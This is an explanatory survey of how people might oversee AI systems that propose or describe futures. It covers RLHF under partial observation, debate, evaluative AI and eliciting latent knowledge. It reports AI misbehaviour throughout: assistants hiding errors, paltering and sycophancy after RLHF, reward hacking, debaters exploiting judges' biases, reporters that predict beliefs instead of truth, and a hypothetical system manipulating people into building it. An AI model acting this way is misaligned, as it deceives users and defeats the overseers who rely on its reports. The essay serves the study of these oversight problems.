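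The most practical version of the proposal limits the search to 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect humanity's future, such as which of 25 AI systems to switch on. This gives 2²⁵ futures, or about 33.6 million. Armstrong thinks so few futures are unlikely to include a marketing world. He also thinks that, because the decisions are important, these futures are much more likely to include an acceptable one than 33 million random futures. He adds the crucial condition that none of the 25 systems is itself trying to satisfy the inspection criteria.

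That condition may be hard to guarantee. In one reader's example, people are deciding whether to buy shares in a small AI company. If they buy, the company will later build a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system will exist only if people choose the future that contains it, so making that future look attractive serves its goal. If evaluators check each future by looking at a predicted image of a random spot on Earth, the system could cover the planet with billboards that argue for building it and explain how. An evaluator convinced by one might build the system even if the decision under review was as trivial as which shoelace to tie first.

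A reader later asked whether Armstrong still saw these cases as arguments against optimising, or as showing the need to model our preferences and our uncertainty carefully. He largely accepted the second view, though he thought some pressure against optimising might still be useful. In the 16-unit example, a system that accounted for two more features of the same kind would choose the even split without a lower bar. But people would have to tell it that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered.

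Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep the search but restrict what it may change. If the system must hold every unlisted feature at its present level, any change that raises the score also raises true value. They admit this is difficult, because the system would have to protect a large and unknown set of features.

They also suggest working in short steps. People give the system a score based on the features they currently care about most, let it change the world a little, and then choose the features again. They care more about a feature when a little more of it would add more value for the resources it takes. When a society spends one unit on some features and seven on others, a little more of the neglected features adds over two and a half times as much value as a little more of the others, so the description should cover the neglected ones. Once the split is even, no choice of two features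 guarantees further improvement. The process would eventually reach the best possible state if the system also held the unlisted features fixed during each step and the listed features were always those that people cared about most and least.

The guarantee for short steps assumes that the system wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Without the first assumption, the safest policy in the model is to switch the system off immediately. Approving a whole future in advance gives up the main advantage of short steps, because people get no chance to notice that a feature has become scarce and add it to the description.

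### What partial views reward

An AI system can also learn to favour appearances through training, without anyone telling it to search for approval. Lang and colleagues prove this for RLHF when the people giving feedback see only part of what happened. As before, *B(s | o)* stands for the evaluator's beliefs and *G(s)* for how good a course of events really is. If we arrange the beliefs in a grid, with a row for every observation *o* and a column for every course of events *s*, we get the *belief matrix* **B**. Multiplying it by the true values *G* gives the value that the evaluator expects after each observation. The *observed return* of a course of events is how good it looks on average:

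$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim P(o \mid s)}\big[(\mathbf{B}\,G)(o)\big]$$

Standard RLHF treats the feedback as if the evaluator had seen everything. If each course of events always produces the same observation, then with unlimited feedback RLHF favours whatever policy, or way of acting, has the highest average observed return. The observed return can be too high or too low, and Lang and colleagues measure the two errors separately:

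$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big)$$

$$E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\ G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with another policy, it looks better and also increases the evaluator's overestimation error, *E*⁺. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces the evaluator's underestimation error, *E*⁻, but produces a worse result. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and leave time to plan, but spends the whole hour proving how much they did.

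Suppose RLHF favours a policy that is not really the best, and does not favour the best one. Lang and colleagues prove that the favoured policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best policy. The reason is quite simple. If *J* is a policy's true average value and *J*_obs is how good it looks on average, then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^{+} - \bar{E}^{-}$$

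where the bars stand for averages. The favoured policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the errors must make up the difference. Either the evaluator overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

The same errors can determine which future an evaluator picks. In this invented example, a wary evaluator takes three points off any future whose description has gaps.

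| Future | True value | To a trusting evaluator | To a wary evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but with little evidence of it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The same, with some of its wealth spent on proof | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Contains a harm that nobody described | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The trusting evaluator picks the future with the undescribed harm and overestimates it by six points, while the wary evaluator picks the one where wealth is spent on proof, perhaps public demonstrations of how healthy everyone is. Wariness helps here, but it still loses a point and rewards the constant displays of happiness that Armstrong expects in a marketing world.

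In Lang and colleagues' example of deceptive inflation, a software assistant learns to hide errors from a trusting user. In their example of overjustification, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a user who is too suspicious of silence teaches the assistant to print long logs that the user would prefer not to read. In small computer experiments, the assistant's behaviour when it could hide errors changed exactly where the theory predicted. The variant with long logs also matched the theory, except in four cases. In another of their examples, a policy can learn to hide bad luck and to spend resources on revealing good luck, even though it controls neither.

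The errors would disappear if the evaluator knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, much like the sophisticated reader in Guo and Spiess's model. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also tried building the user's beliefs into training. In three of four test cases, this produced the best policy and standard RLHF did not, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

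Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough, because feedback cannot distinguish two outcomes that always look the same. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the user's ratings reveal at most an average value for the two cases. A learning system could assign an enormous value to the case with hidden errors and still match every rating. If two futures differ only in something no description mentions, verdicts are no evidence of which is better.

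The theorem does not cover an AI describer, because Lang and colleagues exclude systems that report the outcomes of their own actions. A describer can mislead the user just by omitting a sentence, while the software assistant has to do something to the installation to produce a misleading log. The incentive to mislead is therefore probably at least as strong for a describer, although the theorem does not show this.

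### Evidence from trained models

Recommender systems provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. They choose what to show people by predicting clicks and viewing time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that this contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction. Users give no feedback on what they were never shown, so the system cannot learn from them what it should have offered. But a click is much more impulsive than a considered verdict on a future, so careful evaluators might do better.

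Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, as detailed evidence that RLHF can produce deceptive behaviour in language models when evaluators see only part of what happened or have little time. They also cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which sometimes deceived people by giving false information or omitting something important. The o1 findings are weaker evidence about approval, because a model can deceive people for reasons unrelated to evaluators' feedback.

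The most direct evidence that models tell the truth selectively comes from the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues, where paltering, or misleading people with true statements, became more common after RLHF. They argue that a model becomes indifferent to the truth when it learns to earn ratings in unintended ways. This indifference includes sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as well as empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. An indifferent model would state a true fact only if doing so earned approval.

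In the shop experiments, training on approval increased plainly false claims as well as selective truth, so the results do not show that such training makes models prefer selective truth to lying. A ban on false claims might push a model towards more paltering, since the ban would remove one way of pleasing customers but leave the reward for pleasing them. Liang and colleagues did not test such a ban in the shop.

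The assistant in those experiments also had a fixed set of products to sell, so it could please customers only through what it told them. If it had chosen the products too, it could have picked ones with excellent prices and faults that no customer would think to ask about. It could then have answered every question truthfully and still sold people things they would regret buying.

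## Having opposed parties choose the features

Two opposed parties could choose which features of a future to describe. The *advocate* chooses features to win the evaluator's approval, and the *critic* chooses features to win rejection. Neither is allowed to say anything false, and the evaluator hears both before giving a verdict. Similarly, a shop customer who hears only from the seller may not learn about a product's faults. A second assistant with the same stock list, rewarded whenever the customer kept their money, would have good reason to mention them.

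An evaluator can't ask about a practice they have never heard of, but a critic who knows about it and expects it to horrify the evaluator will bring it up. The evaluator also has less need to guess what an omission means, which was the weak point of disclosure by a single party. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts found that competition alone is generally not enough to inform a buyer who reasons poorly, but that it can make up for poor reasoning if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

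### Two points for each side

If each side may present three features of the six-feature future, the advocate lists health, long life and wealth (+12), and the critic lists work, privacy and self-government (−11). The evaluator then has seen all six and reaches the right total, +1.

With two features each, the advocate leaves out wealth (+3) and the critic leaves out work (−2). The remaining features cancel out, so the tally is 0 and the evaluator has no basis for a verdict. The full tally would be +1, the sum of the two omitted features. But a single describer limited to two features could have produced a tally anywhere from +9 to −9, so hearing both sides has removed most of the error.

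To see when this works, put the benefits in order of size as *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on, and the harms as *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. If each side presents its *k* strongest points, the evaluator's tally differs from the true total by

$$\text{error} = \sum_{i>k} (g_i - h_i)$$

The error is small if the benefits left out weigh about as much as the harms left out, but they may not. Suppose a new industry gives everyone cheap energy, which the evaluator scores at +6, and its waste heat kills the fish in seven rivers, which the evaluator scores at −1 per river. The total is −1, so the evaluator should reject this future. But if each side can mention only two features, the advocate needs only one, the critic can mention only two of the rivers, and the total becomes +4.

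| Points allowed to each side | Tally for the six-feature future (true total +1) | Tally for the seven rivers (true total −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +5 |
| 2 | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | +1 | +3 |
| 7 | +1 | −1 |

The critic can repair this by saying "There are seven such rivers." That single point is worth −7, which brings the tally back to −1. So the verdict depends on whether one feature means one river or all of them, and a limit on the number of features does little until somebody settles that. If the critic may combine seven rivers, it could also try to combine the rivers with the noise and the ruined views, and eventually offer "everything bad about this future" as one point, from which the evaluator would learn nothing.

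The combined sentence may also weigh less than its parts do together. Tversky and Koehler found that people give a category less weight than its members listed separately. People also often respond too little to quantities. If the evaluator scores "seven such rivers" at −5, the tally is +1 and they approve.

A search for futures that do well under this procedure would probably exploit the weakness. If each side can name only two features, replacing one harm of −7 with seven unrelated harms of −1 raises the tally by five, because only two of the seven are counted, but the future is no better. The search would therefore favour futures with a few large benefits and many small harms that no single sentence could cover.

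### Rival frames in politics

Political scientists have long studied people who hear two slanted accounts of the same issue, because voters hear such accounts at every election. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a rally. The share who said yes was 85% when the question began with the importance of free speech and 45% when it began with the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations tended to answer in line with values they already held, so those who cared more about liberty than order were more likely to allow the rally.

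James Druckman (2004) tested the effect of competing wordings of the same facts. Some participants read a problem in one wording only. Others also read the opposite wording, or discussed the problem with people who had. Both kinds of exposure reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it. This suggests that describing a future once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses might reduce the influence of wording on the evaluator's verdict.

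Competition doesn't always work so well. Dennis Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, first measured how persuasive people found various arguments about a plan to limit urban growth. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the plan, and building community was a weak one. Against the plan, economic cost was a strong argument, and doubt about voters' competence to decide such matters was a weak one. Other participants then read different combinations of these arguments. Strong arguments beat weak ones even when the weak ones appeared more often, and a weak argument paired with a strong opposing one could push people to the other side.

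"Strong" here means only that an argument moves people. Chong and Druckman warn that a strong frame can rest on exaggeration or prejudice. Some of the worst harms in a possible future also make weak arguments. A society whose institutions have lost the ability to correct their own mistakes is much harder to picture than a child cured of leukaemia. A critic who can point only to that loss could lose to an advocate who describes the cured child, and repeating the point would not help much.

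In later experiments, Chong and Druckman found that when people heard opposing arguments weeks apart, the more recent one tended to have more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded. An evaluator should therefore hear both sides in one sitting.

### Balanced briefings

Organisers of deliberative polls try to prevent one side from winning on presentation alone. In these events, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire before and after reading a briefing, discussing the issue in small moderated groups and questioning experts who disagree. An advisory committee with members from opposing camps reviews the briefing beforehand to check that it is accurate and gives the best case for each option.

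Members of the committee can object to the other side's wording, to omissions from the draft, and to seven things being counted as one, unlike an advocate and a critic who each write their own list.

Fishkin and colleagues (2021) brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. Compared with a control group that didn't attend, Republicans and Democrats moved much closer together on many proposals and felt less hostile towards each other. This shows that people can change their minds after hearing balanced arguments, but their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Participants may have converged because they learned the same facts or because three days of polite discussion encouraged them to agree.

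It is also hard to tell how much of the change comes from the briefing. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) followed a citizens' jury on the future of a road through an Australian rainforest, and found that much of the change in jurors' views happened while they were receiving information, before they formally deliberated. One small jury is not enough evidence that this is typical, but if it is, whoever writes the briefing has more influence than the long discussion afterwards would suggest.

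Oregon has used panels of about two dozen voters to describe ballot measures. Each panel spends several days hearing from the campaigns for and against a measure, then writes a one-page statement for the official voters' guide. John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues found that people who read such a statement knew more about the measure than people who did not. A similar panel could write the description of a future, so that other evaluators would not need to hear days of testimony. But the description could only include harms that one of the camps knew about, and a future society is much harder to understand than a ballot measure.

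### AI systems on both sides

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using AI systems for both sides. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving et al. say experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

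"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point that the judge can assess, without listing everything relevant to the choice. If both agents are good enough, their failure to find better replies is evidence about all the arguments they did not make.

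This approach has strong theoretical support. Suppose the judge is a computer that can make only quick checks, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. It can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed answer, and any problem in the class PSPACE by judging a perfectly played debate. PSPACE is widely believed to be much larger than NP, and it includes predicting the result of extremely long simulations.

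Two AI systems can narrow a dispute about a long simulation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose Alice and Bob, the two systems, disagree about whether a simulated reservoir will be empty after a million steps. Alice states the reservoir's state at the end and at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains a mistake. Alice then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that this protocol only works for deterministic simulations, where each state has exactly one possible successor, and few people would use a deterministic simulation to forecast a society.

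The same method can settle the number of harms. If the critic claims that waste heat has ruined 40,000 rivers, the two sides can halve the map about 16 times until they disagree about only one river. The critic can then make its case in one sentence, and the evaluator doesn't have to take the number on trust.

In principle, Alice and Bob could debate even the tally. Alice claims that the evaluator would score the six-feature future at +1, with +12 for the first three features and −11 for the last three. Bob disputes the −11, Alice breaks it down further, and soon the evaluator has only one question to answer, perhaps whether they would score the loss of self-government at −5. But this works only if each feature's score is independent of the others. If long life is worth less under rulers whom nobody can remove, checking the features one at a time will miss that loss. The holiday example avoids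 this problem because a missing passport rules out Bali altogether, whereas good medicine and the absence of elections have to be weighed against each other.

Irving and colleagues tested a version of debate in which the agents chose the features. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two agents could see the whole image, and each argued for a different digit by revealing one pixel at a time. Although the classifier was a naive judge, competition between the agents raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

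However, a revealed pixel is part of the actual image. Irving and colleagues stress that agents must not be able to fake the evidence they reveal, because two agents can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin. An evaluator can't look at a future to see whether the rivers have fish. The agents can only reveal a forecast or part of a simulation, and the evaluator has to trust whoever built it.

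*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) analyses a mathematical model of this kind, called a *feature debate*, in which debaters reveal features of the world and the judge averages over whatever remains hidden. Even in this simple model, a debater can have an incentive to confuse the judge or to stall until time runs out. An advocate with a weak case might, for instance, dispute rivers one at a time until the critic has no turns left.

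### When nobody can find the flaw

A false argument can also be too complicated to refute. Suppose the advocate argues in 1,000 steps that a society's water supply will last for a century, and one step is wrong. The critic may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to find the error in any reasonable time. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) compares it to factoring large numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime, but no known method can quickly find the factors of every such number.

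If the evaluator asks which step fails, the critic has to guess, with one chance in 1,000 of being right. If the guess is wrong, the evaluator finds the step sound and sides with the advocate. The advocate doesn't have to know where the error is either, so a system trained to win could produce such arguments without planning to deceive.

The evaluator could easily be confident in every step and wrong about the whole. If each of the 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be right, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that they are all right is

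$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The proposed remedy is for the second debater to give a probability for each step instead of calling it true or false. The first debater can challenge a probability, but if it can't tell which step is wrong, it can't show which probability is too high or too low. The evaluator could then see from a list of 99.9% estimates how weak the argument is.

The protocol's guarantee depends on stability, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer much. That assumption may be reasonable for the water supply, but it is harder to accept for a verdict on a future whose score totals +1, because slightly different estimates for two or three features could turn approval into rejection.

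### How accurate the judges are

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised two questions about debate that experiments had yet to answer. One was whether telling the truth remains easier than lying when the statements are hard to check. The other was whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Early experiments mostly used statements that were easy to check. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read, while two AI debaters who could read them argued for different answers and quoted passages. The system verified the quotations, so they worked much like revealed pixels. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges 76%, compared with 48%. In another group of experiments that year, debate did not consistently beat having the judge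 answer directly when the judge could see everything the debaters could.

Judges did worse when they heard from only one adviser, especially a capable one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment that assigned AI advisers to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and this made the judges less accurate. A describer with no opponent is in much the same position as these advisers.

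Newer experiments have tested people on claims they cannot easily check. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments little known outside their fields, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of one AI model then argued for opposite claims in three turns each of at most 100 words. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, and AI judges also took part.

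| Judges and what they heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, one adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, debate followed by a confidence-weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72% | 48% |

The changes for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Debate improved people's judgments substantially, but more than four in ten were still wrong afterwards, and guessing would have got half wrong. Of all the judgments Carro and colleagues pooled, 61% were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 after reading the arguments. Only about 28% of judgments were that confident, so acting only on those would leave most futures undecided.

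Voting helped, but discussion after the debate did not noticeably improve people's accuracy, and among AI judges it sometimes did harm. In panels of copies of a single model, outnumbered judges who were right changed their minds more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong. Panels of different models showed the reverse. If a developer asked seven copies of one model for a quick verdict, the copies would probably conform to the majority rather than give seven separate opinions.

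According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helps a weak AI judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so an evaluator might not need a long exchange. The same paper cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system. All four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

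Researchers have also started to train models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a weaker AI judge decides. Models trained this way did less *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than models trained without an opponent. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training made models more accurate at mathematics while the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

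### Winning without being right

Debaters can exploit human judges too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both sides had the same evidence and began by presenting true facts that favoured their case. In some debates, one side also used jargon, fallacies, extra length or early claims meant to anchor the reader's judgment. Overall, these tactics shifted verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not it accused the culprit.

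Too few people read each of the four tactics for the researchers to say which ones worked. The tests also somewhat favoured manipulation, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one AI judge. The longer versions added a supporting reason, so the effect was not purely one of style. Only one side used the tactics in any debate. If both did, the effects might cancel out, or the honest side might have to argue badly to keep up.

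All these experiments could measure accuracy because the researchers knew the right answers: the digit in the image, the contents of the story, the scientific fact, the culprit. Nobody has a right answer to check a verdict on a future against. Part of the verdict is factual, such as whether people in that future can vote their rulers out, and the evidence that debate helps people with hard factual claims carries over to this part reasonably well. The rest depends on how much the evaluator minds those facts. If a debate leads them to score the loss of elections at −3 instead of −5, we can't tell from these experiments whether their judgment has improved.

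Persuasion is easier to measure than accuracy on questions like these, and AI systems are now very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The main measure was how far people's agreement with a political position moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something neutral. Random members of the public moved it by 4.7 points, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points. AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

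Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, and every evaluator of a distant future knows little about that future.

Each conversation in these experiments had a single, unopposed persuader, so the results do not show that an AI advocate could win approval for a bad future against an equally skilled AI critic. They do count against using a human as the critic. A human who wrote 54 words while an AI advocate wrote many times that number would be at a serious disadvantage, even with the better case.

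The AI lost its lead when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and keep its messages to about 50 words. It then did no better than debaters who had had eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. Equal limits on length and speed might therefore give a human critic a fair chance. But they would also bring back the problem of the seven rivers, because the restricted AI's conversations ran to about six exchanges, which would leave a critic roughly 300 words to describe everything wrong with a world.

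## Letting the evaluator ask questions or see simulated outcomes

A critic still decides what the evaluator hears, just as an advocate does. The evaluator could take over that choice by asking the describer for particular facts, or could watch a simulation of a plan's outcome before giving a verdict. Either gives the describer less control over which features come up, as long as the answers are honest and the simulation is not itself a selective description.

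### Evidence on request

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, imagines two friends with equally good judgment. Bluster tells you which decision is right and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it, but never offers an answer. When Miller described them during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Yet most AI decision-support tools work like Bluster, recommending an option and explaining why. Miller cites research in which people ignored good recommendations or followed bad ones, and often paid little attention to the explanations.

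Miller proposes *evaluative AI*, a form of *hypothesis-driven decision support*. The person picks an option to consider, the system supplies evidence for and against it, and the person turns to another option if that evidence is unfavorable. Miller bases this on research showing that experts use intuition to narrow the field to a few likely options, then examine these one at a time. He recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes and enough time to explore, which fits the approval of a future rather well. An evaluator inclined to approve a plan would ask what counts against it, then ask the same about the alternatives.

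Two experiments from 2024 reached different results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge from six features whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Their system calculated how strongly a feature *x* supported a price range *h*:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

This *weight of evidence* is positive if the feature is more common among houses in that price range than among other houses. One group of participants saw the system's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction. The third group made the most accurate estimates. Le and colleagues had chosen the houses so that the system was wrong about half of them. The group that saw its predictions agreed with 74%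 of its mistakes, while the third group agreed with 53%. The third group also rejected more of its correct predictions, but the difference was smaller (24% against 18%).

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) added a group with no help, and it hid the evidence from another group until people asked for it. The 375 participants used 20 personal characteristics to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, and they could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. The table gives their average Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

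| Help from the AI system | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, so asking for evidence may not be worse than having no help. But there was no sign of a benefit, and it took people longer. Only 63% of those who could ask for evidence opened it in every round. When participants explained their decisions afterwards, those with no help mentioned about three characteristics each, while those who could ask for evidence mentioned 1.6, so the system may have replaced some of their own thinking. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, and the system was not much better at the task than the participants.

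Le and colleagues compared showing evidence for every option only with other kinds of AI help, which may explain part of the disagreement. Seeing evidence for every option probably makes people less likely to follow a bad recommendation, but it may not lead to better decisions than they would have made alone.

Judging a future is harder than the tasks in both experiments, where everyone could see all the features from the start and the system only suggested how much each one mattered. Someone evaluating a future has to learn the features from the system too. They choose which option to examine, but the system still chooses the evidence. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the true price was high.

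### Whether the answers report what the system knows

An evaluator who asks the right question still depends on the system to report what it knows. Christiano named this the *informed oversight* problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article in an online AI alignment encyclopedia, states it formally. An agent *A* produces an action *y*, and an overseer *B* rewards the agent with *B(y)*. The action's real value to the overseer is *U(y)*. Training the agent to maximise the reward works if *B(y)* is an *efficient* estimate of *U(y)* relative to *A*, which means roughly that the agent cannot predict when the estimate will be too high or too low.

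A describer that can predict an evaluator's errors can gain approval without proposing better futures. Suppose evaluators rate a future three points too high whenever the devices that record people are hidden. A describer that knows this can gain three points by proposing futures with microphones inside the walls.

The problem can arise even when the overseer is more intelligent than the machine. A critic may judge stories much better than the machine that produced one, but may not know that the machine copied it from an obscure magazine.

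One possible solution is to show the overseer how the agent reached its action. *Informed oversight*, a page on the forum LessWrong, points out that the overseer would then need to understand how the agent's mind works. Language models that reason in ordinary words seem to make this easier, but reasoning does not guarantee an honest answer. When Liang and colleagues told several models from 2024 to reason before replying, paltering became more common, by 11.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini. They did not test whether an overseer who read the reasoning could spot the paltering.

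Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined a harder version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal calculations might reflect the theft, while a person watching the camera would think the diamond was safe. So the designers train a second component, the *reporter*, to answer questions using those calculations, but they can train it only on cases where people know the right answer.

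Two different reporters would do equally well in training. The honest one translates what the system knows into words, while the other works out what a person would conclude from the camera and reports that. Their answers differ only when the person is wrong, and nobody can include those cases in training because nobody knows the right answers to them. Christiano and his colleagues considered many ways to favour the honest reporter and described a situation in which each might fail.

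Asking questions would not expose a reporter that answers by predicting what the evaluator would conclude from the forecasts they had seen. If the evaluator asked whether people could vote their rulers out, the reporter would give the answer it expected the evaluator to reach, whether or not it was true. Further questions would not reveal the problem, because the answers would all come from the same picture of the evaluator's beliefs and so would be consistent with each other.

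Ordinary training can also make a model's claims diverge from its beliefs. In their simulated shop, Liang and colleagues estimated a model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers of a multiple-choice question, then compared them with what the model told customers. After RLHF, the statistical association between the facts and the model's claims fell from 0.58 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model had no information about the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had that feature 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Liang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had reduced the model's commitment to reporting the truth more than it had confused the model about what was true. This is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that the information can still be found in the model, but the researchers knew which question to ask and could check the answer against a table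 of products.

An overseer could rate the agent's action and add a bonus for how informative its explanation is, but Saunders objects in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose a future is rated 7 if nobody mentions its worst feature and 2 if the describer explains it, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 3. The describer then gets 7 for staying silent and 5 (2 plus the bonus) for explaining. A bonus above 5 would make explaining score higher, but a very large bonus would also give the describer a reason to propose futures that need a lot of explaining.

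### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Suppose the system reports all the information it has about whatever the evaluator asks. The evaluator can then choose which features of the future to hear about by asking specific questions, but they need to know what might be wrong to ask the right ones. If they ask a general question instead, such as "What else should I know?", they don't need that knowledge, but the system chooses what to describe.

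Other people could prepare the questions in advance. Suppose they wrote a list of 100 questions, at least one of which would expose any harm that the describer concealed. An evaluator with time to ask only one, drawn at random, might have only a 1 in 100 chance of catching a given concealment. That could still deter a describer during training if the penalty were more than about 100 times what it gained by concealing the harm. Saunders's proposal in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* depends on a similar list. He assumes that the overseer can specify a set of advice that always contains at least one piece that would expose concealment, and that the agent correctly understands the altered rewards. The first assumption is very hard to meet for a distant future, because the people who write the list may know as little about that future as the evaluator does.

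Longer questioning also gives the describer more opportunities to persuade. Armstrong's siren worlds, with their hidden harms, can win inspectors over during the inspection. Suppose each question has a 10% chance of exposing the harm, and each answer that doesn't expose it has a 5% chance of winning the evaluator over for good. After five questions, there is a 37% chance that the evaluator has found the harm and a 17% chance that the describer has won them over. However many questions the evaluator asks, the chance of finding the harm never rises above 69%.

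The right length for an inspection therefore depends on how persuasive the answers are compared with how much they reveal. A describer trained on approval would probably improve more at persuading than at revealing information.

### Judging after the outcome

An evaluator who could see how a plan turned out would not have to think of every question beforehand. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI assistants that give advice. People usually rate advice as soon as they receive it, so their rating includes a guess about what will happen if they follow it, and the assistant can raise the rating by making that guess too optimistic. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. It uses simulation because making people live through bad advice would be slow and sometimes unethical.

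The *foresight value* of an interaction is how well the person expects things to turn out. The *hindsight value* is how well a *world model*, a system that predicts outcomes, expects them to turn out. In slightly simplified notation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

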